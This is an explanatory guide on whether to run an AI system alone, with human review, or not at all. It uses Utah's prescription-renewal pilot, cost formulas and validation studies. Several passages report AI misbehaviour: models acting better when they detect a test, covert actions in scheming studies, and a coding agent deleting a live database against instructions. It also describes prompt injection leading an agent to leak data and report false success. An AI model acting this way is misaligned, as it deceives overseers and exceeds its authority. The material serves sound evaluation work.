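# Deciding whether an AI system should run alone, with human review, or not at all

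## The three options and how to compare their costs

An organisation that has built or bought an artificial intelligence (AI) model usually tests it before relying on it. The tests can show, for example, how often the model is wrong, but not how much the organisation should let it do. The organisation can let the model act on its own, have people check its output first, or not use the model and leave the work to people. Hospitals, banks, benefit offices and car makers all face this choice, as do companies that use AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer.

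The choice depends on how much harm each error does as well as how often errors occur. A model that is wrong once in a hundred cases may be too dangerous to run alone if each error does serious harm, while a much less accurate model may be good enough for sorting holiday photographs. Human review takes paid time and helps only when the reviewer notices what is wrong.

### A case from Utah

In October 2025 the US state of Utah agreed to let Doctronic, a health technology company, use an AI system to renew prescriptions, which the law otherwise reserves for licensed professionals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. A patient proves their identity online and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against a pharmacy database,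 asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health, then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

Human review decreases over three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician licensed in Utah reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the system sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and physicians review all of them afterwards. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. The state later changed the first threshold. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can move to the next phase, and it cannot advance if it misses a benchmark.

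Each of the three options had a serious advocate in the dispute over this programme. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, called for the programme's immediate suspension. It argued that patients who keep refilling a medicine without an assessment may stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years. State officials refused a day later, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They said a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill decision, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated refills, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

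### What each option involves

A system runs alone when its output takes effect without a person checking that case first, even if someone checks it later. In Utah's second phase, physicians read every renewal, but the patient may already have the pills by then, so the system is running alone. Under human review, a person checks an output and can change or stop it before it takes effect. The third option is not to deploy the system. People then do the work as before, or some of it goes undone where there are too few of them.

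People use the phrase "human in the loop" for several different jobs, which blurs these distinctions. A person may approve each output, as Utah's physicians do in the first phase. A person may instead watch the system and intervene when something looks wrong, so that outputs go ahead unless the person objects. Utah's pharmacists are in roughly this position, since they can see that a renewal came from an AI system and may refer it to a doctor, but don't have to approve it as a physician would. Or a person may audit all or some of the outputs afterwards. An audit comes too late to prevent the errors it finds, but it can limit harm that develops slowly or expose a fault before it affects more patients.

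A newer Utah pilot, in which Nolla Health's app prescribes acne creams and gels, uses a lighter schedule of physician review for a milder kind of medicine. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued, review those for the next 400 patients weekly after they are issued, and then spot-check at least 10% each month. The company's chief executive argues that the likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. If he is right, each error does less harm than a mistaken renewal of a heart medicine, and less checking in advance makes sense.

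Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, propose a general scheme that assigns the AI a role according to a task's risk and complexity. The AI acts autonomously on simple tasks where errors are minor and easy to reverse, assists people on intermediate tasks, and argues against people's draft decisions on tasks that are both complex and dangerous. They see no justification for leaving AI out. Yet they also cite a 2023 study of healthcare pathways by Dai and Singh, who found that avoiding AI sometimes gave better outcomes for intermediate-risk patients, whose cases were the most uncertain. That finding is hard to reconcile with a rule that AI always has something to add, so it is safer to keep non-use as an option and assess its costs.

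### The basic measures

In an invented example, a renewal system handles 1,000 requests, of which 100 need a doctor's attention and 900 are sound. The system sends 90 of the 100 problem cases to a doctor and wrongly renews the other 10. It renews 855 of the sound requests and needlessly sends the other 45 to a doctor. Its error rate, the share of outputs that are wrong, is 55 out of 1,000, or 5.5%. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it detects, is 90 out of 100, or 90%. Its specificity, the share of non-cases it correctly clears, is 855 out of 900, or 95%.

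Testers report sensitivity and specificity separately because the error rate combines unsafe renewals with needless referrals. The error rate also depends on how many requests need a doctor. If 300 of the 1,000 requests needed one, a system with the same sensitivity and specificity would have an error rate of 6.5%, up only from 5.5%, but unsafe renewals would rise from 10 to 30.

Testing a limited number of cases gives only an estimate of any of these rates. A confidence interval shows the uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. If a reviewer finds 10 errors in 250 cases, the estimated error rate is 4%, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 2% to 7%.

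Many models also give a confidence level with each answer. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of answers given 90% confidence are right. Calibration matters most to organisations that send only the doubtful cases to a person.

Two further measures describe the reviewers. The catch rate is the share of the system's errors that reviewers notice and correct. The wrong-override rate is the share of the system's correct outputs that reviewers change to incorrect ones.

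Early results from Utah show how hard these measures can be to interpret. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that over five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of requests, and physicians judged 31% of those escalations overly cautious. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians.

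The 91% is the rate at which physicians agreed with the AI, so the other 9% are not necessarily AI errors. Officials told the medical board, in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides, that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. Some of the disagreements may therefore be cases where the reviewer was wrong to override the AI. Some of the agreements may also be errors. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the physician might approve the renewal for the same reason the AI recommended it.

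### The expected cost per case

With these measures an organisation can put the options on one scale. The expected cost of an option is what a case costs on average, counting each possible loss in proportion to its probability. Let e be the model's error rate, L the cost of an error, c the cost of a review, k the catch rate, s the wrong-override rate, h the cost of having a person do the case from the start, and e_h the error rate of people working without the model. Then the costs per case are:

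- Running alone: eL
- Human review of every case: c + e(1 − k)L + (1 − e)sL
- People only: h + e_h L

If the model runs alone, the organisation pays for the model's errors. The formulas leave out the cost of running the software, which is usually small by comparison. If people review the model's output, the organisation pays c for every case, plus the cost of the errors that reviewers miss, which make up e(1 − k) of all cases, and of the correct outputs that they spoil, which make up (1 − e)s. If people work without the model, the organisation pays for their time and their mistakes.

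*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) uses a similar calculation for software that reads fields such as amounts from documents. Accepting a field costs (1 − q)L and reviewing it costs c + r_H L, where q is the probability that the field is correct and r_H is the probability that it is still wrong after review. Review is cheaper exactly when q is less than 1 − r_H − c/L. In the terms used above, q is 1 − e and r_H is e(1 − k) + (1 − e)s. Splitting r_H this way separates approving everything, which gives a low catch rate k, from changing correct answers, which gives a high wrong-override rate s. These two reviewer faults have different remedies.

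Other versions assume that the reviewer makes no errors. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) does this and gives manual review a fixed cost per patient. Even then, the best policy stops using review once its cost is high enough. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study from environmental AI, counts the expected consequence of reviewer error as well as the cost of review. This is more realistic and can change which option is best.

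The numbers in this example are illustrative. The model errs in 4% of cases, and each error costs $500. A review costs $6, and reviewers catch 60% of errors but introduce errors into 0.5% of correct outputs. A person working from scratch costs $15 per case and errs 3% of the time.

Running the AI alone then costs 0.04 × $500 = $20.00 per case. Review costs $6.00 for the reviewer's time, 0.04 × 0.40 × $500 = $8.00 for missed errors and 0.96 × 0.005 × $500 = $2.40 for wrong overrides, a total of $16.40. Having people handle cases without the AI costs $15.00 + 0.03 × $500 = $30.00, so review is the cheapest option. If the organisation had assumed perfect reviewers, it would have put the cost of review at $6.00 and expected to save $14.00 per case compared with running the AI alone, almost four times the actual $3.60.

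Changing one input at a time is enough to make each of the other options the cheapest:

| Case (illustrative) | Model error rate | Catch rate | Running alone | Human review | People only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4% | 60% | $20.00 | **$16.40** | $30.00 |
| Reviewers catch less | 4% | 15% | **$20.00** | $25.40 | $30.00 |
| Model errs more | 12% | 60% | $60.00 | $32.20 | **$30.00** |

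In the middle row, the reviewers cost more than they save by catching errors. In the bottom row, the reviewers are competent, but the model is so poor that checking its work and dealing with the errors they miss costs more than doing the work by hand.

How good must reviewers be before review beats running alone? The two options cost the same when

eL = c + e(1 − k)L + (1 − e)sL.

Moving the caught errors to one side gives ekL = c + (1 − e)sL, and so

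k = [c + (1 − e)sL] / (eL).

In the starting case this is ($6.00 + $2.40) / $20.00 = 0.42. Reviewers must catch at least 42% of the errors, or letting the model run alone would cost less. If reviewers never wrongly overrode the model, 30% would be enough.

Under the formula, the more accurate the model is, the larger the share of its errors reviewers must catch to justify their cost. With the other numbers unchanged, the break-even catch rate is 42% for a model that errs 4% of the time and about 85% for one that errs 2% of the time. At an error rate of 1%, it exceeds 100%, so even a reviewer who caught every error would not save enough to cover the $6. Measuring reviewers' performance is a more reliable way to tell whether they reach these rates than trusting a manager's confidence in them.

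The same algebra gives the error rates at which the decision changes. With a catch rate of 60%, running the system alone is cheapest below an error rate of about 2.8%, human review is cheapest from there to about 10.9%, and using only people is cheapest above that. A test with 10 errors in 250 cases would give an interval of roughly 2% to 7% for the error rate, so the organisation could not tell whether the true rate was above or below 2.8%.

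The Utah figures illustrate how the choice of what to call an error can matter as much as the test itself. If every disagreement by the first physician counts as a model error, the rate is 9%, and using that rate in the example, review saves about $19 a case compared with running the system alone. If only the renewals that neither physician endorsed count as errors, the rate is 3% and review saves less than a dollar a case. Neither figure is a true error rate, and the dollar amounts are not Utah's.

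*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates US food-benefit payments in which an AI system flags suspect payments and staff try to correct them. The results show how much staff performance can affect the number of jurisdictions that reach a target. When staff corrected 60% of the real errors the AI flagged, 17 jurisdictions reached the target through review of flagged cases alone, and 24 did when ordinary review of unflagged cases was added. With perfect correction, the counts were 21 and 27. When staff corrected 80% of flagged errors but the AI's detection rate was cut from 80% to 60%, the counts were 17 and 25, so weaker staff and a weaker model had about the same effect. Failed corrections also used up review time, just as c in the formula applies whether or not the reviewer catches anything. The correction rates are assumptions, not observations of staff at work.

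### Where the sum fails

The formulas compare average costs, which can hide what matters most. The law can also rule out an option regardless of its cost. Even where the law leaves a choice, in several situations an organisation should not simply pick the option with the lowest average cost.

Errors are rarely equally serious, but the formulas give them all the same L. Suppose 40 errors cost $500 on average, with 39 costing $100 each and one costing $16,100. If reviewers catch 24 of the 40, their catch rate is 60%, well above the break-even point. But if all 24 are $100 errors, the reviewers have prevented only $2,400 of a $20,000 loss, or 12%. In the worked example, review would then cost $26.00 per case, and running alone would cost less. The formula should therefore use the share of harm that reviewers prevent instead of the share of errors they catch, and an organisation can measure that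 only by grading errors as well as counting them. Utah has made a start on this. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reports that Doctronic rated its early disagreements with physicians on a medical risk scale, and that none of the reported cases ranked above "minor-to-moderate risk".

Wrong overrides also need a separate cost estimate. In Utah, the second physician endorsed roughly six of every nine renewals that the first had questioned. If each of those six was a wrong override costing $500, review in the example would cost about $43 per case, making it the most expensive option. But a needless request for a laboratory result may cause only a delay and a small bill. At $50 per wrong override, review would cost about $17 per case and again be the cheapest option.

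In payment fraud, an analyst can separate these costs. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) compares automation with a policy of reviewing everything. It adds the review costs saved and the fraud that the model blocks but reviewers would have missed. It subtracts the fraud that the model approves but reviewers would have caught, and the trouble to legitimate customers whose payments the model blocks. The paper calls its cost values sensitivity parameters, not market prices. It is sensible to treat L the same way, by trying a range of values to see whether the decision changes. In the worked example, review beats running alone only if an error costs more than $312.50.

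When harm cannot be undone, putting the right value on it is not enough. If a death is given any finite value, enough saved minutes will outweigh it in a sum of average costs. Utah's office instead becomes less willing to permit a pilot as the harm from a wrong answer grows and becomes harder to reverse, and it has so far kept emergency care and unstable patients out of its pilots. An organisation can do something similar by first setting a ceiling on the risk of irreversible harm, then comparing costs only among the options that stay below it.

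The value of an audit also depends on whether the harm can be reversed. If reviewers check every case after the output has taken effect, at the same $6 per case and with the same 60% catch rate, the errors they find account for an average of $12 of harm per case, ignoring wrong overrides. The audit recovers its cost on the cases it covers only if reviewers can still undo at least half of that harm. They probably can if the error is a mistaken 90-day renewal of a vitamin, but not if it is a severe drug interaction on the first day. In that situation, the audit is useful only for what reviewers learn about later cases.

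Expected cost per case also doesn't show the risk of errors that strike many cases at once. If 4% of 100,000 renewals a year are wrong, scattered at random, the yearly loss is close to $2 million. If instead there is a 4% chance each year that a faulty update makes every renewal wrong, the loss is $50 million in a year when that happens and zero otherwise. The expected cost is $20 per case either way, but few organisations would be indifferent between the two. Thousands of doctors seldom make the same mistake in the same week, but copies of one model can. Deliberate attacks can also affect many cases, because a trick that works once may work for everyone who learns of it. Outside testers hired to attack the Doctronic system found potential vulnerabilities, although Utah's office believes the pilot's safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users.

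The comparison also depends on whose costs are counted. Suppose an error costs $500 in total, but the company running the system pays only $200 and patients bear the rest. Running alone then costs the company $8.00 per case and review costs it $10.16, so the company would drop review even though review is cheaper overall. Utah's arrangements partly address this problem by letting patients keep their right to sue and requiring companies to carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves. But TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford University finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if prescribing errors injure patients. Doctronic must also hold the state office harmless against claims arising from its work, so the officials who approve the move to lighter checking do not expect to pay for the errors that follow.

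A cost comparison can also leave out benefits to others. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least part of their territory, and a patient who cannot get a renewal may stop taking the medicine. That harm should be counted under the people-only option, in addition to staff time. Doctronic charges $39 for a video visit with a doctor and, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, $4 for an AI renewal, but these published prices show neither that harm nor what the work costs. About three months into the pilot, the state office acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, so nobody can say how much benefit patients would have lost if the programme had been suspended, as the board proposed.

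Finally, the formulas treat the catch rate and the cost of a review as independent, but both depend on how much time the reviewer has. At $120 an hour, $6 buys three minutes. If the number of cases doubles and the staff does not, each case gets 90 seconds and the cost of a review falls to $3. But if the shorter review lowers the catch rate from 60% to 15%, the total cost per case rises from $16.40 to $22.40, which is more than having no reviewers at all. If reviewers keep taking three minutes per case, a queue builds up, and a patient waiting in it may run out of tablets. The pressure on reviewers is likely to grow if the system succeeds. One of Doctronic's founders hopes that offloading routine tasks to AI will let doctors manage thousands more patients than they do today. An organisation that measures its reviewers during a quiet pilot should measure them again at the workload they will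 have after it.

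## Whether test results hold where the system will be used

The cost formulas use an error rate measured on test cases collected in a particular place with particular equipment. If the cases in daily use differ, the true error rate may be higher, and the option that seemed to have the lowest cost may not have it. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the cases a system handles in use and those used to build or test it. To look for it, an organisation first has to describe the operating context, meaning the people, inputs, equipment, workload and rules in place where it will use the system.

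### An eye-screening system in Thai clinics

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Its health ministry aims to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness. Nurses had been photographing patients' eyes and sending the images to a specialist elsewhere for a reading, which could take up to ten weeks. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that Google's system identified signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

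For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the system. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject poor ones. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some nurses lost time retaking or editing photographs that they believed showed healthy eyes. The clinics also had to upload images over slow internet connections, and one nurse said hers had screened only ten patients in its first two hours.

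The system usually read the photographs it accepted correctly. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) measured its accuracy on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. Its sensitivity for vision-threatening disease was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists who read the same images as a safety check. Specificity was about 95% for both.

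The rejected images can still change what those figures mean for a clinic. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, and that the system rejects the photographs of 20% of both ill and healthy patients. Among the other 800 patients, it wrongly refers about 33 of the 720 who are healthy. If the clinic also refers everyone with a rejected photograph, it sends another 180 healthy people for referral. Specificity is then 95.4% on the readable photographs but only about 76% across all 1,000 patients.

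In response, Google's researchers had eye specialists review the rejected images alongside patients' records, so the clinics no longer referred all of those patients automatically (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This reduced unnecessary journeys without requiring a more accurate model.

### Writing down the operating context

The description should be specific enough for someone who has never visited the site to design a test from it. For an eye-screening system, it might look like this:

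| Item | What to record | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Who takes the photographs, their training and how many patients they see an hour | Have the same staff use the system at their normal pace |
| Input sources | Where and in what light staff take the photographs | Run every photograph from several ordinary weeks and count rejections as well as errors |
| Equipment | Camera models and internet speed | Repeat the test on each camera and time the results on the clinic's own connection |
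| Case mix | How many patients have the disease, how severely, and their ages and backgrounds | Measure sensitivity and specificity on local patients, overall and by group |
| Excluded conditions | Patients the system should not assess, such as those with earlier retinal surgery | Enter some of these cases and see whether anything stops them |
| What happens next | Who reads rejected images, and how far patients travel after a referral | Follow cases to the end and count delays and needless visits |

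Excluded conditions are easy to overlook because they usually come from the design of the original study. Raumviboonsuk and colleagues left out patients who had already had laser treatment or surgery on the retina. Their accuracy figures don't cover such patients, so a clinic needs a way to recognise them before the system gives a result.

The people who produce the inputs can matter as much as the equipment. MDedge, a medical news site, reports on a Temple University study in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics. Medical assistants took the pictures in primary care, while the specialty clinics used a photographer trained in eye imaging. Training may not explain the whole gap, because the patients may have differed. Still, a primary care clinic that relied on the specialty figure would plan for only about a third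 of the ungradable photographs it should expect.

Chatbots get their input from users in conversation. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports on a study from Adam Mahdi's group at the University of Oxford, which found a communication gap between chatbots and the people who consulted them. The group gave 1,298 members of the public written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group that used its usual sources. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Still, the gap is a good reason to test a chatbot with the people who will use it, because the models' scores on the written scenarios alone did not reveal it.

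### Validation at a new site

Once the organisation has its description, it can run the system on cases from a place that was not involved in building it. A well-known example of test results that did not hold is a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a US maker of hospital record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

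In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents and related data, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the hospital's alert threshold, specificity was 83% and sensitivity was 33%, so the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis even though, as Patient Safety Solutions notes, it raised alerts on 18% of all patients.

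Part of the difference came from what each side counted as sepsis. The Michigan researchers used diagnostic criteria from US public health and Medicare authorities. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of them said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes and was too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model can score well on past records by detecting that suspicion, yet give little warning in use.

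Michigan's result did not show how well the model would perform elsewhere. In other validations, its AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. It did better than the first version on every measure at every site. Its AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 was also in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported from its own tests, so this time the developer's figures held up. The sites still differed considerably:

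| Health system | AUC | Score at which the model detects 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

A hospital like Michigan that copied Emory's threshold of 37 would detect fewer than 60% of its cases, perhaps far fewer. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour before a blood count was available. If those patients count as missed, the model detected about 42% of Michigan's cases and 54% of Emory's, instead of 60% at both (last column).

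Even a large validation at the right hospital can mismeasure a model's accuracy. The 2026 study identified sepsis partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics, so it could not count cases that nobody treated. The hospitals were already using the model's alerts, and an alert may prompt a doctor to place the orders that later mark the patient as a sepsis case, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, which suggests that this effect was small.

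Local data can also reveal differences between products that otherwise look similar. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a comparison of eight systems, all approved for use in Europe, on 201,438 routine screening encounters in north-east London. All eight detected at least 95.8% of cases of the most advanced disease, but the share of encounters with no visible disease that they wrongly flagged ranged from 4.3% to 61.4%. Across England's programme, the best system would spare human graders about 1.7 million encounters a year, and the worst 572,000.

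### Results by subgroup

A good average can hide poor results for a small group. If a system is right for 97% of 900 patients and 77% of another 100, its overall accuracy is 95%. Testers therefore report results separately by age, sex, ethnicity or type of case, for example.

In the London comparison, each system's results typically varied by less than two percentage points between groups. Wong and colleagues likewise found in 2026 that the sepsis model's performance varied with how common sepsis was in each group, with no major departure from that pattern they could attribute to age, sex, race or ethnicity alone. These results are reassuring, but only for the groups the researchers compared. Ethnicity is also only a rough guide to retinal pigmentation, which directly affects the image and overlaps a great deal between ethnic groups, so Retinal Physician recommends measuring pigmentation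 as well.

Small groups also produce few errors, so their true error rates are very uncertain. A hospital with 40 patients in a group may find no problem there simply because it has too little data.

### Degraded, missing and hostile inputs

Testers degrade inputs on purpose to find out how the system handles poor ones. They blur an image, delete a laboratory value or cut a connection, then check whether the system stops, continues correctly or gives a confident wrong answer. The Thai system stopped when its inputs were poor, which was inconvenient but safer than giving an unreliable answer.

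Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, applied this approach to agents built on 15 language models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on general research tasks and simulated airline customer service. The researchers made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed the names and formats of data, and reworded each instruction in five ways without changing its meaning. They then divided accuracy under each disturbance by ordinary accuracy, so an agent that fell from 80% to 60% would score 0.75.

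Most models coped well with failed tools and changed formats, but their tolerance of rewording varied widely. Some that recovered from a technical fault did worse when a customer reworded the same request. An organisation whose customers write in their own words should test with real messages, because a developer's neat instructions will overstate how well the system performs. The researchers caution that they tested only some of the changes agents meet in practice. Simulated faults also tend to occur one at a time, whereas a real failure at a supplier may affect every case for a day.

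None of this involved an attacker. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) treats resistance to deliberate attack as a separate property. Its example is prompt injection, in which a malicious person plants instructions that lead an agent to carry out an unauthorised task. AgentDojo, a set of tests for prompt injection, records how many tasks an agent completes normally, how many it completes under attack and how often the attacker succeeds. All three measures are necessary because an agent that refused to read any email would be safe from attacks by email but would fail at every task that required reading it.

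An attack that succeeds in 2% of test attempts may succeed more often in real use, because attackers repeat whatever works. A test can prove that a weakness exists, but a failed attack shows only that one attempt did not work. The written operating context shows who can give the agent text to read, which helps in judging the risk. An agent that reads only documents written by staff is much less exposed than one that opens messages from the public.

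### Repeated runs of the same task

A language-model agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next with nothing changed. This can't be seen from a single run per task, so Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. They scored an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if half succeed.

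Two imaginary agents that both succeed in 90% of runs show why consistency matters to the decision. The first always completes the same nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth, so its consistency is 1. The second has a 90% chance of completing each task on each run, so its consistency is (0.8)² = 0.64, and it completes a given task five times in a row only 59% of the time. An organisation using the first agent can keep the tenth task for people, but it can't isolate the second agent's failures this way because that agent may fail at any task.

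Consistency was low across all the models tested, even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness where they could. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can attempt a task in more ways. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose much faster. The customer-service result is based on 26 of the original 50 tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent used only one software setup, and another setup could give different results.

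Repeating a test shows only whether an agent is consistent. An agent that issues the wrong refund every time is perfectly consistent, so consistency is useful only alongside a check that the answers are right.

### Models that recognise a test

Anyone relying on these tests assumes that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. An eye-screening model processes a photograph the same way in both settings. But recent language models can sometimes detect that a task is artificial, for instance because the company in it is obviously invented, and may then behave better than they otherwise would.

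Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Both recognised tests of agents more accurately than tests of ordinary chat.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* describes training two OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from the user. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they were probably being tested. When the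 researchers altered that reasoning, covert actions became rarer if the model believed it was in a test and more common if it did not. They could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

Later that month, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that some kinds of misbehaviour became more frequent when it suppressed patterns inside the model that it associated with recognising a test. These findings concern models that their makers have since replaced, and the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones.

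A bad result still counts against a system even if the model recognised the test, but a good result is weaker evidence than it looks, particularly about honesty and obedience to rules. A test is harder to recognise if it uses records of real work or runs in shadow mode, where the system handles live cases but its outputs have no effect. Shadow mode is more difficult with agents because they need replies to their actions. If an agent asks to cancel a booking and the cancellation isn't real, somebody has to invent the booking system's reply.

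### Matching weaknesses to the three options

Suppose testing has produced a list of weaknesses. For each one, the organisation needs to know whether software can detect the affected cases while the system is running, and whether a person who looked at the output would see the error. The answers point to different ways of using the system:

| | A person would see the error | A person would miss the error |
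|---|---|---|
| **Software can detect the case** | Send these cases to a reviewer and let the rest run alone | Exclude these cases and have people do them from the start |
| **Software can't detect the case** | Have people review every output | Count the weakness against deployment |

The blurred photographs in Thailand belong in the top left. The system could detect that an image was poor, and a specialist with the patient's records could often resolve the case. Some agent failures also belong there. Rabanser and colleagues mention a Replit coding assistant that deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to. Software can detect a command to delete a database and hold it until a person approves it, without requiring approval for the agent's other work.

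A sepsis score calculated without a blood count belongs in the top right. The record system can detect that the count is missing, but a nurse who sees only a low score cannot tell that it is unreliable. The hospital should withhold the score and have staff assess the patient without it. Likewise, if the software in Utah can detect that a patient skipped a question, it should refer the patient for a full consultation, because the reviewing physician sees only the same record.

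In the customer-service tests, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. A clerk can see the mistake by comparing the amount with the booking, but software often can't pick out the doubtful cases. The agent's stated confidence is one possible signal. Rabanser and colleagues found that it matched average accuracy better in recent models than in earlier ones. On the research tasks, however, it had not become noticeably better at separating successes from failures, and in some of the newest models it had become worse. An organisation that can't tell which outputs are doubtful has to pay for a review of every case.

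The bottom-right case is the most serious. Suppose an attacker's hidden instruction leads an agent to send private data to a stranger, and the agent then reports that it finished the task normally. If neither the software nor the reviewer detects a problem, more review of the reports helps very little. The organisation might change the operating context, for example by removing the agent's ability to send messages outside the company. If the agent can't do the job without that ability, people should do the job instead.

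Such a weakness does not always rule out a system. In the worked example, an error cost $500 and using only people cost $30 per case. If undetectable errors occur in 1% of cases, they add $5 to the average cost of any option that uses the model, and the model may still be worth using. At 6% they add $30, which is as much as using only people, and any reviewers' pay is extra. When the harm is irreversible, the system must also stay under the ceiling on risk, and it may fail to do so even at 1%.

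The comparison also has to include what people would miss without the system. When the first sepsis model did not flag a patient with sepsis, staff had no output to review, so the error belongs in the bottom right. If doctors and nurses watch patients as closely as they did before, that patient is no worse off than in a hospital without the model. If they begin to treat the lack of an alert as a sign that the patient is safe, the model does harm, and testing only its scores won't reveal it.

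An organisation should test its answers to both questions before relying on them. It can run its detection software on errors it has already found and on sound cases, and count how many of each the software flags. It can also mix known errors into reviewers' ordinary work to see how many they catch. Even qualified reviewers can miss disease that the software finds. In the Thai study, the specialists who served as the safety check had a lower sensitivity than the system.

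## How much testing supports running without a person

A short run of good results is weak evidence that a system is reliable, even when the test cases match the conditions it will run in. A system that errs in 2% of cases has a 13% chance of handling 100 cases without a mistake (0.98^100 ≈ 0.13). Before letting a system run alone, an organisation needs to know both how many errors the test found and how high the true error rate could still be.

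### Tests with no errors

Suppose a system makes no errors in n cases, and the cases are independent, so that an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. If the true error rate is p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

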